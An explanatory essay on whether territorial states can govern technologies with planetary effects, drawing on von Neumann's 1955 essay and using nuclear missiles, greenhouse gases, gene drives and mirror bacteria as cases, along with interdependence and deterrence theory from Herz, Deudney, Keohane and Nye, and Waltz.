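# Technologies with planetary effects and the limits of national and regional institutions

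## The question, and John von Neumann's statement of it in 1955

Some technologies have planetary effects, which can reach any part of the earth regardless of where they begin. Long-range nuclear weapons are the familiar example. Burning coal and oil is another, because the carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. Most of the bodies that govern such technologies are territorial institutions, meaning states and regional unions of states whose authority stops at their borders. A government can license a factory or close a laboratory at home, but it has no such power abroad, even when the effects of a foreign factory or laboratory reach its own territory.

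Can territorial institutions cope with technologies that have planetary effects, and if not, what could replace them or make up for what they lack? The mathematician John von Neumann stated the problem concisely in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an article for the American business magazine *Fortune* that writers on technological risk still return to. His argument depends on a few ideas from law and economics.

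### State, sovereignty, international organisation, externality

The *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American governments, contains a well-known legal test of what a state is. A state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A people without a territory of its own therefore does not pass the test.

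States have sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines as supreme authority within a territory. "Authority" here means a recognised right to command, which is more than the power to coerce, and "supreme" means that nobody inside the borders stands above the holder. Outsiders also may not interfere with how a sovereign governs. The entry compares the recognition that states give one another to a no-trespassing law for private property. The comparison is useful here because a no-trespassing law keeps out people but not smoke.

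An international organisation is a body with its own legal personality, set up by a treaty or another instrument under international law. This definition comes from the Centre for International Law's text of the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up. A state has general competence, while an international organisation exists to carry out specific functions, according to the commentary on the articles in *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011). The Charter of the United Nations bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members and bars it from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Regional bodies can go further.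 Members of the European Union now share control of trade policy and, in many cases, currency with the Union, but keep control of defence. They are still states defined by their territories.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision causing it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) uses the standard example of a factory chimney. The owner counts the costs of production but ignores the harm to the neighbours, so the factory produces too much. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax the polluter by the amount of the harm. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that the parties could bargain to a solution if property rights were clear and bargaining was easy. Both remedies need an authority over all the parties, to levy the tax or uphold the rights. Greenhouse gases harm the whole world, and no such authority exists for them. Helbling finds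 few mechanisms to make those who profit from emitting them pay.

### The argument, step by step

When he wrote the essay, von Neumann was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the American nuclear programme. Born in Budapest in 1903, he had helped to found game theory (the mathematics of strategy) and had built a computer that played a key role in making the hydrogen bomb. The essay was part of "The Fabulous Future", a series for which *Fortune* asked prominent Americans, including the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, to imagine the country in 1980. Ellenberg (2025), in *The Prophet of the Atomic Age*, singles out von Neumann's piece as the one that did not share the series' cheerful tone.

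The argument that von Neumann made in *Can We Survive Technology?* can be set out in seven steps.

1. Industrial progress consists of cheaper energy, easier control of human actions and reactions, and faster communication. Each strengthens the others, and together they speed up large-scale operations of every sort.
2. People cannot use most of this speed to finish sooner. Reaction times, habits and other facts of human physiology and psychology fix the time that most processes take. So people carry out larger operations in the same time, and the area that a technology affects grows.
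3. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth there was room for this growth. Industry spread over more of the globe, political units merged into larger ones, and the expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. It worked as a safety factor.
4. The earth has a fixed size, and the expansion has reached that limit or come very near it. A wider field of operations can no longer absorb the next acceleration.
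5. Most of the new technologies tend to affect the earth as a whole. To be more exact, someone at any one point can project their effects to any other point.
6. Existing political institutions rest on geography.
7. There is therefore an "intrinsic conflict with geography", and with the institutions that rest on it. This is what he calls the maturing crisis of technology.

The second step is the most original, and it fits trade and administration well, because a faster ship or telegraph mostly gave merchants and ministries a larger territory to run. It fits war less well. In von Neumann's account of nuclear weapons, a minor invention could decide a conflict before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Speed has shortened the process there, and the danger arises because people still need as long as ever to respond.

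Von Neumann took his first evidence from war, to show that the size a country needs to be safe had kept growing. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. After 1945, even without the atomic bomb, better aircraft and communications might have been enough to make Russia too small as well. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

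The sixth step, that agreement among separate territories will be too slow or too weak, gets only a few words in the essay, but the political conclusion depends on it. States have long used treaties to handle things that cross borders, such as mail and shipping, so the reach of a technology does not by itself create a crisis of institutions. Von Neumann plainly believed the sixth step, but he asserted it without showing it. He thought the "concert of powers", or any international organisation that did the same work, rested on a more fragile basis than ever before, because two superpowers held enormous destructive force and the other countries were nearly defenceless. His opening diagnosis was that the setting of technical progress had become "both undersized and underorganized". Nobody can enlarge the earth, so people can address the crisis only by changing how the world is organised.

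### Energy, automation, communications and climate

Von Neumann's examples range from technologies that were nearly ready to speculative ones. He judged that fission reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States, and were perhaps already cheaper in countries where fuel cost more. He thought that in a few decades energy might be free, with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals. He expected the main trend to be the systematic transmutation of elements, which he called alchemy.

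On automation, von Neumann wrote that an aircraft might carry a thousand vacuum tubes, the switching devices of the day. The largest machines held up to 10,000 tubes, up to five times as many crystals and perhaps more than 100,000 magnetic cores. They performed millions of operations a second, with a few errors a day or week. He thought better control depended on communicating information better within a machine or organisation, and he called progress in this area explosive. Transport was also improving, but more steadily.

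Von Neumann gave the most space to climate control. No one can change the amount of sunlight that reaches the earth, but the climate also depends on the fraction the earth keeps, which small causes seemed able to shift. Carbon dioxide from industry, more than half of it released within the last generation, might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, reflecting sunlight. Von Neumann estimated that it might have cooled the world by six degrees if it had stayed for fifteen years, and that five such eruptions would probably have done the same. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present, and another fifteen degrees of warming would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. People might change the climate on purpose, for example by spreading a microscopic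 layer of coloured matter over ice so that it absorbed more heat. He put the cost at roughly that of building the railways or another major industry.

These examples do not support the fifth step equally well. Cheap energy and automatic factories spread through trade and imitation, which borders can slow. Climate control would affect other countries directly. Measures in the Arctic might govern the weather of temperate countries, and measures in one temperate region might upset another a quarter of the way around the globe. Von Neumann thought this would merge the affairs of nations more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had.

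### Why he rejected bans

These technologies were also all both useful and potentially destructive, often through the same knowledge. The knowledge needed to improve the climate, for example, would also serve climatic warfare. For this reason, among others, von Neumann rejected the idea of banning the dangerous technologies and keeping the rest.

The first reason was technical. Von Neumann argued that the parts of technology and its underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technical progress would stop a dangerous branch from developing. As evidence he cited military secrecy, which keeps some research separate from the rest for perhaps five years. He guessed that a division between useful and harmful subjects would disappear within ten years.

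His next objection to a ban was political, and it bears most directly on territorial institutions. A lead of a few years may be worth having in military research, but a ban has to last. Because useful techniques are close to harmful ones, and the harmful ones have military value, whoever broke the ban would benefit. Someone would therefore have to enforce it worldwide. He remarked that an authority able to do that effectively would have to be so wide in scope and so perfect that its existence would show that international problems had already been solved, rather than provide a means of solving them.

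Von Neumann's main objection to prohibiting invention was that it went against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He could imagine a ban only after the feared disasters had happened and people had lost faith in technological civilisation. The Second World War had not destroyed that faith, as the quick recovery of industry in the worst-hit areas showed.

Economists still discuss this part of the essay. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether faster science is certain to benefit humanity, and describes von Neumann as sceptical of the two natural responses to dangerous technology, which are to develop only the good kind or to slow science as a whole.

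Von Neumann's remark about a world authority is a sound argument against a ban that must be permanent and nearly perfect, but it proves less than it seems to. Rivals who distrust each other may still gain from a partial restraint that makes a weapon rarer or delays its arrival, and this requires a much more modest authority. How much his argument rules out therefore depends on whether a ten-year delay has value, and he conceded that even a few years can matter in military affairs.

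### What he offered instead

Von Neumann thought that ending war as an instrument of national policy would be a far better solution than banning inventions, but he did not count on it. The revulsion against war that followed 1918 had lasted barely twenty years. The practical case against war was stronger than ever, but people had believed that before and fought anyway.

Von Neumann thought the remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", taken day by day or year by year. He denied that any cure for progress existed and held that only relative safety was possible. Near the end, however, he wrote that states would exploit global climate control once it became possible, and that it would be necessary to develop "new political forms and procedures". He did not describe these or mention a world government, although proposals for a world authority over atomic energy dated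 from 1946. He also warned readers against taking current reform plans too seriously, since most first guesses about how technology changes politics turn out wrong. In the closing passage, which has been reprinted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he was a professor, he asked only for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

The two recommendations are hard to reconcile. Small decisions need someone with the authority to make them, and von Neumann said that no one had that authority over planetary effects.

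### What became of the forecasts

Von Neumann's forecast of automation held. *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century*, an annotated reprint of his essay on the Fabius Maximus blog, calls the forecast a good summary of the decades after 1955. It also credits him with noticing the threat from carbon dioxide ten years before a report to President Johnson made it widely known. Energy did not become free, and the industrial transmutation of elements did not arrive. Fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than people in the 1950s expected.

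In 1945 von Neumann backed a proposal to use computers to influence the weather. Fleming's *Will Geoengineering Bring Security and Peace?* (2012) describes the *Fortune* essay as a change of mind, but von Neumann had changed his mind only about the politics. He still thought intervention would probably come within a few decades, because he expected scientists to be able to predict its results soon, but they could not. According to AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes*, the United States was spending more than twenty million dollars a year on weather modification in the early 1970s without convincing results, and it cut the budget sharply between 1972 and 1975. The American military also seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply routes without success. After the operation became public, states agreed in a 1976 convention to renounce hostile environmental modification. The convention is weak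 evidence against von Neumann's view that states will exploit whatever becomes possible, since the weapon they gave up had not worked. Later proposals to reflect sunlight have aimed to counter global warming.

Global warming has turned out to be a better example than the one von Neumann chose, deliberate climate control. He brought up carbon dioxide to show that people might one day control the climate. As AIP points out, ordinary pollution was already altering the atmosphere on a larger scale than the planners of climatic warfare had imagined, without new industry or hostile intent.

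## What it means for a technology to have planetary effects

Von Neumann's claim about the reach of the new technologies covers both effects that spread worldwide and effects that can be aimed at one place. Carbon dioxide from a power station warms the whole earth and cannot be directed at a single country, whereas an army can aim a missile at Lisbon and leave the rest of the world untouched. Both effects are planetary because each can reach any part of the earth from wherever it starts.

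The definition concerns what could happen, so a missile that is never launched still qualifies. To "reach" a place means to arrive there without the help or permission of the people who live there. This requirement is mainly what distinguishes planetary effects from three things that resemble them.

### Regional, widespread and voluntary effects

Some effects cross borders but stay regional. In November 1986, water used to fight a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel washed tonnes of pesticide into the Rhine, killing fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream. The pesticide crossed several borders, but a spill from a Dutch factory could not have reached Basel, which is upstream. Acid rain travels further. Sulphur dioxide from power stations stays in the lower air for a few days, which is long enough for British and German emissions to acidify lakes in Scandinavia but too short for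 them to reach Brazil.

It is safer to call a technology's effects planetary than the technology itself, because one machine can have both local and planetary effects. Although there are more than a billion cars, a crash in Lima injures nobody in Oslo, and each government can set its own speed limits. But the carbon dioxide in car exhaust spreads around the world.

Trade connects almost every country, and a failed harvest in one can raise the price of bread in most of the others. But a government can close its ports to goods. Doing so may be ruinously expensive, which makes the distinction between links a state can and cannot cut less sharp in practice than in the definition, but no government can keep out carbon dioxide, however much it spends.

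### Four routes

An effect can travel round the world by delivery, mixing, coverage or self-copying.

**Delivery** means carrying something to a chosen place. The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space at about seven kilometres a second, rising more than a thousand kilometres and covering 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour. A missile with a range of 12,000 kilometres can reach about two thirds of the earth's surface from a fixed silo, and missiles on submarines can reach the rest. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Satellites detect the heat of the engines almost at once, so the target learns who is attacking, but this does little to stop the attack. The United States designed its interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a few warheads, while Russia has well over a thousand on long-range missiles.

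**Mixing** depends on how long a substance stays in the air compared with how long winds take to spread it. Winds carry a gas round its own band of latitude in a few weeks and through its hemisphere in a few months, but air takes about a year to cross from one hemisphere to the other. Sulphur dioxide near the ground leaves the air before it can spread worldwide. Methane lasts about a decade, the refrigerant CFC-12 about a century, and part of any carbon dioxide release thousands of years, so all three spread everywhere. Height also matters. Sulphur particles in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, last a year or two and can form a haze over the whole globe.

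Mixing also makes it harder, though not impossible, to trace where a gas came from. After 2012, global emissions rose of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that governments had agreed to phase out. Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded plumes of it when the wind blew from certain directions, and in 2019 researchers traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China.

**Coverage** means that a signal is available everywhere at once. A satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator can reach about a third of the earth, and three can serve nearly everywhere except the poles. A satellite in low orbit covers a much smaller area, so satellite internet operators need hundreds or thousands of them. Light in a glass cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message can go halfway round the world in about a tenth of a second. Coverage is the weakest of the four cases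 under the definition, because governments control the stations where cables come ashore, and a satellite signal has no effect until someone on the ground switches on a receiver.

**Self-copying** differs from the rest in its arithmetic. A missile or a tonne of gas does only as much as the sender put into it, whereas something that copies itself draws on the resources of its hosts, so a tiny release can end up as large as a big one. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program of 376 bytes, doubled its infections about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached some nine tenths of the vulnerable servers on the internet within ten minutes. Pathogens need bodies and journeys, and are slower. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and by 11 March 2020 there were cases of Covid-19 in 114 countries. (The file of an AI model copies as cheaply as any other,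 though so far it has mostly been people who do the copying.)

| | Where must the source be? | Can the target shield itself? | Can anyone trace the source? | How fast does the effect arrive? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Within range, or at sea | Barely, and only against a few missiles | Usually, within minutes | About half an hour between continents | No |
| Mixing | Anywhere | No, it can only adapt | Partly, from air samples and fuel records | Weeks to about a year | By waiting: a year or two for particles, centuries or more for carbon dioxide |
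| Coverage | In orbit, or anywhere on the network | Yes, by jamming, filtering or disconnecting | Usually | Under a second | The sender can switch it off, but people keep what they have learned |
| Self-copying | Anywhere with hosts | Sometimes, with closed borders, vaccines or software patches | Often not with certainty | Minutes for software, months for pathogens, years for gene drives | Rarely |

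The last row covers cases that vary considerably. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept Covid-19 from spreading widely for well over a year, which an island can do against a virus that travels in people. Spread can also be reversed. A worldwide campaign eradicated smallpox by 1980, but that virus lived only in humans, and no other human disease has been eradicated.

### A gene drive released in one country

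A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than the usual share of offspring. Animals carry their chromosomes in pairs and pass on one of each pair, so a gene on only one chromosome normally reaches half the offspring. A drive built with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place. The cell then repairs the break by copying from the chromosome with the drive. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

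Suppose that the copying never fails, the drive does not harm its carriers, and the animals mate at random. An animal then passes the drive to all its offspring unless it inherited an ordinary chromosome from both parents. If a share *q* of chromosomes carries the drive in one generation, the share in the next is 1 − (1 − *q*)². Starting from one chromosome in a hundred, the drive reaches about 72 per cent after seven generations and more than 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about one per cent.

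A gene drive spreads less reliably in real populations than in theory, because some cuts heal wrongly and leave a sequence the drive can no longer recognise, and because animals do not mate at random across a continent. In a London laboratory, however, a drive that makes female mosquitoes infertile wiped out caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a main carrier of malaria in Africa, within seven to eleven generations. Such a drive is attractive because malaria kills around 600,000 people a year.

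Whether a gene drive could have a planetary effect depends on the species. *Anopheles gambiae* lives in sub-Saharan Africa, so a drive in that mosquito could cross dozens of borders, but its effect would still be regional. House mice live on every inhabited continent and stow away on ships, so a drive in mice could in principle spread worldwide. Something similar has already happened naturally. The P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself within a cell, spread through wild fruit flies around the world in a few decades of the twentieth century.

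Countries can also want different things for the same species. New Zealand wants to get rid of its brushtail possums, which are native to Australia and protected there. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who helped propose CRISPR gene drives in 2014, has since worked on versions meant to fade out after some generations, so that a community could use one without deciding for others.

A government has authority over gene drives within its own territory but not beyond it. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives, to stop work in the country. The order does not bind neighboring Ghana, and mosquitoes carrying a drive released there could cross the border.

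The Convention on Biological Diversity is the treaty that comes closest to covering the matter, but the United States has not joined it. In 2018 the convention's members called for caution over releases of gene drives. In August its scientific committee sent forward a draft decision, *Synthetic biology* (2026), with the wording on precaution still in square brackets, which mark text that governments have not agreed. A proposal for a new expert group was also in brackets, alongside an alternative text that called such a group unnecessary. The draft's numbered paragraphs mention neither gene drives nor mirror life. Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the technology, complained that the committee's meeting had left major differences unresolved. But at the end of October the members adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, as the convention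 announced in *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria do not exist. They are a hard case because the concern is about the whole living world, and because nobody can settle by experiment whether that concern is justified without taking the risk.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution cannot produce one because it works in small steps and everything would have to be reversed at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory. Chemists can already make large working mirror proteins and mirror strands of DNA and RNA a thousand or more units long, and other researchers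 are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. If they succeed, the same method should produce a mirror cell when used with mirror parts.

Until recently, making mirror cells was a respectable ambition. DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist, recalls a 2018 workshop of the US National Science Foundation where none of the 80 or 90 people present thought mirror cells were a bad idea. The article also gives an estimate that making one would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. In 2019 the foundation awarded two grants to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

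In December 2024 Glass and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They write that most of them had begun as sceptics, and they first argue that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to grow. Its enzymes would have the wrong shape to digest many ordinary nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well on those alone. Many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients.

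Mirror bacteria might also evade natural defences. Immune systems cut foreign proteins into pieces and display the pieces to the cells that organise a response. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, and many of the microbes that eat or poison bacteria might also fail to kill it. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread even if it grew slowly, as long as it divided faster than it died. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

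One objection is that the mismatch would also hinder a mirror germ. Many germs cause disease by using proteins that grip particular molecules in the host, and a mirror germ's proteins would not fit. The reply in the *Science* paper is that bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries and leaks in the gut, and the immune system clears them. A mirror bacterium that the immune system could not clear would not need specialized proteins to multiply. The danger therefore depends on how badly immunity would fail, and the evidence on that comes from single mirror proteins, because no whole mirror cell has ever existed to test. The reply seems strong enough to justify caution, but it falls well short of a prediction.

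Speakers at a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, disagreed. Some stressed how uncertain the subject is, or thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating organism. One view was that it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

If the concern is right, mirror bacteria would do worse on the five questions than any existing technology. Drug companies might develop antibiotics for people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Built-in safeguards, such as making the bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, could fail through evolution or error, and Adamala and colleagues think a later engineer could remove them fairly easily. They conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They want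 funders to refuse such work and governments or others to control a few crucial ingredients, above all a complete mirror genome or set of mirror proteins. They would not restrict research on single mirror molecules, because some could become long-lasting medicines.

Official bodies have largely accepted this assessment. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) calls catastrophic harm plausible and says that countermeasures for every species at risk would probably be impossible. It also notes that scientists disagree about where to draw the line, with some drawing it as early as the mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Secretary-General's panel of scientists, proposed in *Mirror Life* a global forum to define "red lines" well before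 the technology is feasible. In October, the European Commission's independent ethics advisers favored prevention over countermeasures in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*.

None of this binds laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four chairs include the presidents of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, is preparing recommendations to governments. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor. Even without one, researchers seem to be holding back for now. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several scientists who signed the warning have given up their own work on mirror cells, and the signatories do not believe that anyone is now trying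 to make mirror bacteria.

### Where an effect starts and where it falls

A planetary effect can be felt anywhere, but some territorial institution usually has authority over its source. A power station stands in some country, and so does a laboratory that breeds a gene drive. Even a missile submarine on the high seas belongs to a state that builds it, crews it and gives it orders.

Foreign monitoring and national enforcement are sometimes enough. After researchers used foreign instruments to trace rising CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Only that government could shut down the source. A few years of illegal production had done limited damage, because the harm depends on how much of the gas people release.

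RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* starts from the premise that mirror bacteria would endanger everyone, whoever created them. It concludes that the United States must work with rivals, above all China, because an agreement only among allies could provoke a race. RAND also warns that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. Every government with a capable laboratory would therefore have to control the work there before any harm had occurred. Most people exposed to a planetary effect have no say in the place where it starts, so they need to know whether control there is enough.

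## The interdependence argument: shared danger requires shared government

One way to protect people from a danger that starts elsewhere is to put them under the same government as the people who cause it. Countries routinely do this within their borders. For example, residents who fear the chemical plant in the next town can turn to a regulator with authority over both towns.

Interdependence is a condition in which what happens in one country depends on what others do. Since 1945 many writers have argued that it has become so dangerous that the whole earth needs the same remedy. The military version of their argument runs as follows:

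1. People are secure only under a government that covers the whole area within which others could quickly destroy them.
2. Technology sets the size of that area.
3. Since the arrival of thermonuclear weapons and long-range missiles, the area has been the earth.
4. People therefore need government on the scale of the earth.

Von Neumann accepted much of this argument in 1955, since he thought weapons had outgrown every existing country, but he did not call for a world government. The political scientists John Herz and Daniel Deudney have developed the argument most fully, though Herz had doubts about its conclusion.

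### Herz and the "hard shell"

In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), John Herz argued that the sovereign state could no longer be relied on as the basic unit of protection. According to Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005), Herz reasoned that a modern state's legal authority rested on its "hard shell" of defences, which kept other armies out. He credited the idea to the philosopher Leibniz, for whom a ruler was sovereign if he could compel his subjects and nobody could compel him except by war. A prince who had to let a superior keep a garrison in his country was not sovereign.

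Blockades, ideological propaganda and bombers had all cracked the shell before 1945, and nuclear weapons went round it. People had seen this coming for a long time. Herz's notes cite Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783 and imagined ten thousand soldiers coming down from the clouds. No prince could afford enough troops to guard against that, Franklin thought, so balloons might persuade rulers that war was folly. Herz also noticed a change in who could join the club of states. The League of Nations had turned away applicants that could not defend themselves, Liechtenstein among them, while the United Nations hardly considered the matter. (Liechtenstein, which has had no army since 1868, joined the United Nations in 1990.)

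Herz is best known for the security dilemma. States cannot be sure of one another's intentions, so each arms to be safe, its neighbours arm in reply, and all end up less safe even if none wanted to attack. This made him doubt that interdependence would bring nations together. He wrote in 1942 that it had set off a struggle to dominate the world "in order to be secure from the world". During the Cold War he gave the modest practical advice that each bloc should respect the existing lines through Germany and Korea, whatever it thought of their legality. He hoped that a universal interest in survival would come to outweigh narrower interests, but he saw that only states could act on it.

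### Deudney and violence interdependence

Deudney, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, uses the term "violence interdependence" for how much serious violence the people in an area can do to one another. In *Theory Talk #60*, an interview with Theory Talks, he divides it into four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. Anarchy, which in this literature means only the lack of a common authority, is tolerable when violence interdependence is weak or strong, though life may be nasty. When it is intense, people cannot be secure under anarchy and need what he calls substantive government.

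On this view, the need for shared government depends on how far apart people are and how quickly they can attack each other. Two medieval kingdoms a month's march apart could manage without a common ruler, but two households on the same street could not, because either could kill the other overnight. Technology has brought whole continents closer to the position of those households. An express train in 1900 took about an hour to travel 100 kilometres, and a warhead in space covers that distance in about fifteen seconds.

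Deudney (2016) concludes in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* that nuclear weapons have made violence interdependence intense everywhere. Unless a catastrophic war comes first, he expects countries to leave anarchy and accept a kind of world government, by which he means binding mutual restraints rather than a world state.

Scientists have since identified further possible dangers. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes how researchers in the 1970s realised that a large nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer. In the 1980s others calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for several years. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this. If the effect is large, the smoke would spread through the atmosphere and harm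 the attacker even if nobody struck back, as well as countries that were never targeted.

### Repair, reform or revolution

Deudney identifies three schools of thought on how politics must respond to nuclear weapons. The **repair** school sees them as one more in a long line of weapons and holds that states should keep seeking safety through military strength, with better strategy, more options and new weapons to counter the old. Deudney thinks this school has had the most influence on the policy of nuclear states.

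The reform school of thought relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making it suicidal for the attacker. Its members also want diplomacy and arms control because they worry about accidents and crises that nobody can stop. They would change how states arm themselves but leave states in charge.

The **revolution** school holds that survival requires a different world political order and removing nuclear weapons as far as possible. Some of its members want a world state, while others fear that one would become a tyranny. Only this school accepts the whole interdependence argument. Deudney sympathises with it, which may explain why the word "repair" makes its opponents' approach sound superficial.

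The popularity of the three schools has not followed the size of the danger. Revolutionary thinking was dominant from 1945 to about 1960, and flourished before the superpowers had built large arsenals or anyone knew much about how nuclear war would affect the climate. Many people then expected a nuclear war soon. During most of the Cold War, when the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, the main debate was about how to deter. People seem to have become used to the danger as the years passed without a nuclear war, or else deterrence had given them a reason for confidence.

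### Damage without violence

Another version of the argument, which doesn't involve weapons, holds that shared damage requires common rules. The philosopher John Dewey gave an early form of it in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which Deudney counts among his main influences. Dewey argued that industry creates new "publics", groups of people affected by the same activity, who need forms of government suited to their shared problems. These publics may cross existing borders.

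Not every cross-border effect creates such a need, however. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish between sensitivity and vulnerability. A country is sensitive to what others do if their actions quickly impose costs on it before it changes its own policies. It is vulnerable if those costs would continue even after it changed them. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to a rise in price, but if only one has oil of its own to develop, the other is more vulnerable.

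Japan was sensitive to American farm policy in 1973, when the United States briefly banned soybean exports. Japan bought nearly all its imported soybeans from the United States, and the ban caused alarm about the price of tofu. The Japanese government later helped to finance soybean farming in Brazil. The Maldives, by contrast, is vulnerable to other countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Most of its land lies about a metre above the sea. It can build sea walls or raise islands at great expense, but it cannot remove the cause through its own policies, since even closing all its power stations would have no noticeable effect on sea level.

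Only vulnerability gives a country much reason to want common rules, since a merely sensitive country can protect itself. Countries are not equally vulnerable, and Keohane and Nye treat this difference as a source of power, because the less dependent side loses less if negotiations fail. This is a problem for the hope that shared danger will produce shared government. The Maldives needs an agreement on carbon dioxide far more urgently than the United States does, and it has much less to bargain with. Even where every country is exposed, those whose consent matters most may be among the least worried.

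States can also adopt common rules without forming a common government. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and each government enforces the limits on its own territory.

### Deterrence as a substitute for government

The military version depends on the claim that nobody is secure without a common government over everyone who could quickly destroy them. Britain and France are an obvious difficulty. They have no common government and each has submarines that could wreck the other within an hour, yet hardly anyone in either country worries about this. Insecurity evidently depends on intentions as well as the ability to destroy. A defender of the argument can answer that the friendship could end while the submarines remained, so a common government is a kind of insurance. But it is imperfect insurance, because people under one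 government also fight each other, as in the American Civil War, which killed more Americans than any foreign war has.

Rivals are a harder case for this argument, and the main objection there comes from deterrence. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist who saw international politics as a contest among states with no authority above them, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear arms make such a world safer. He reasoned that leaders often misjudge conventional wars because they think they can win with few losses. They cannot expect that when the enemy might destroy several of their cities, and even a small arsenal makes that possible.

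A small arsenal might be enough to deter an attack. Suppose that an attacker would gain *G* if the victim did not respond and lose *L* if the victim struck back, and that the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. The attacker can expect a net gain only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so the threat of retaliation deters an attack when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be ninety-nine times the gain, a chance of just over one per cent is enough.

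Stirk cites other scholars who reached similar conclusions. Robert Jervis thought nuclear weapons had the same effect as giving defence the advantage over attack, and John Mearsheimer thought the superpowers would probably have feared each other more without them. The record since 1945 partly supports their view. The United States and the Soviet Union never openly went to war with each other. India and Pakistan have fought since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but they kept the fighting limited. Nobody can say how often these countries would have fought without the bomb, so the record cannot settle the matter.

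In 1957, Herz identified a flaw in the logic of deterrence. Both sides want to avoid a suicidal war, but neither can be certain that the other will act rationally, so each allows for a rash attack. Each then realises that the other is doing the same, and has to allow for that too. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, and a government might strike because it thinks its enemy expects it to strike. Submarines that can survive an attack weaken this objection considerably, because a country that can retaliate later has less reason to fire first. They do not remove the objection, since leaders in a crisis may still doubt that their orders would get through.

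Accidents are a different problem because they do not depend on anyone's calculation. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it. Deudney lists such accidents among the reasons to think the risk is higher than people used to believe, along with new evidence of how much luck contributed to the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Waltz's side can reply that no bomb exploded in any of these cases and that the people in charge were careful, as fear of the consequences should make them.

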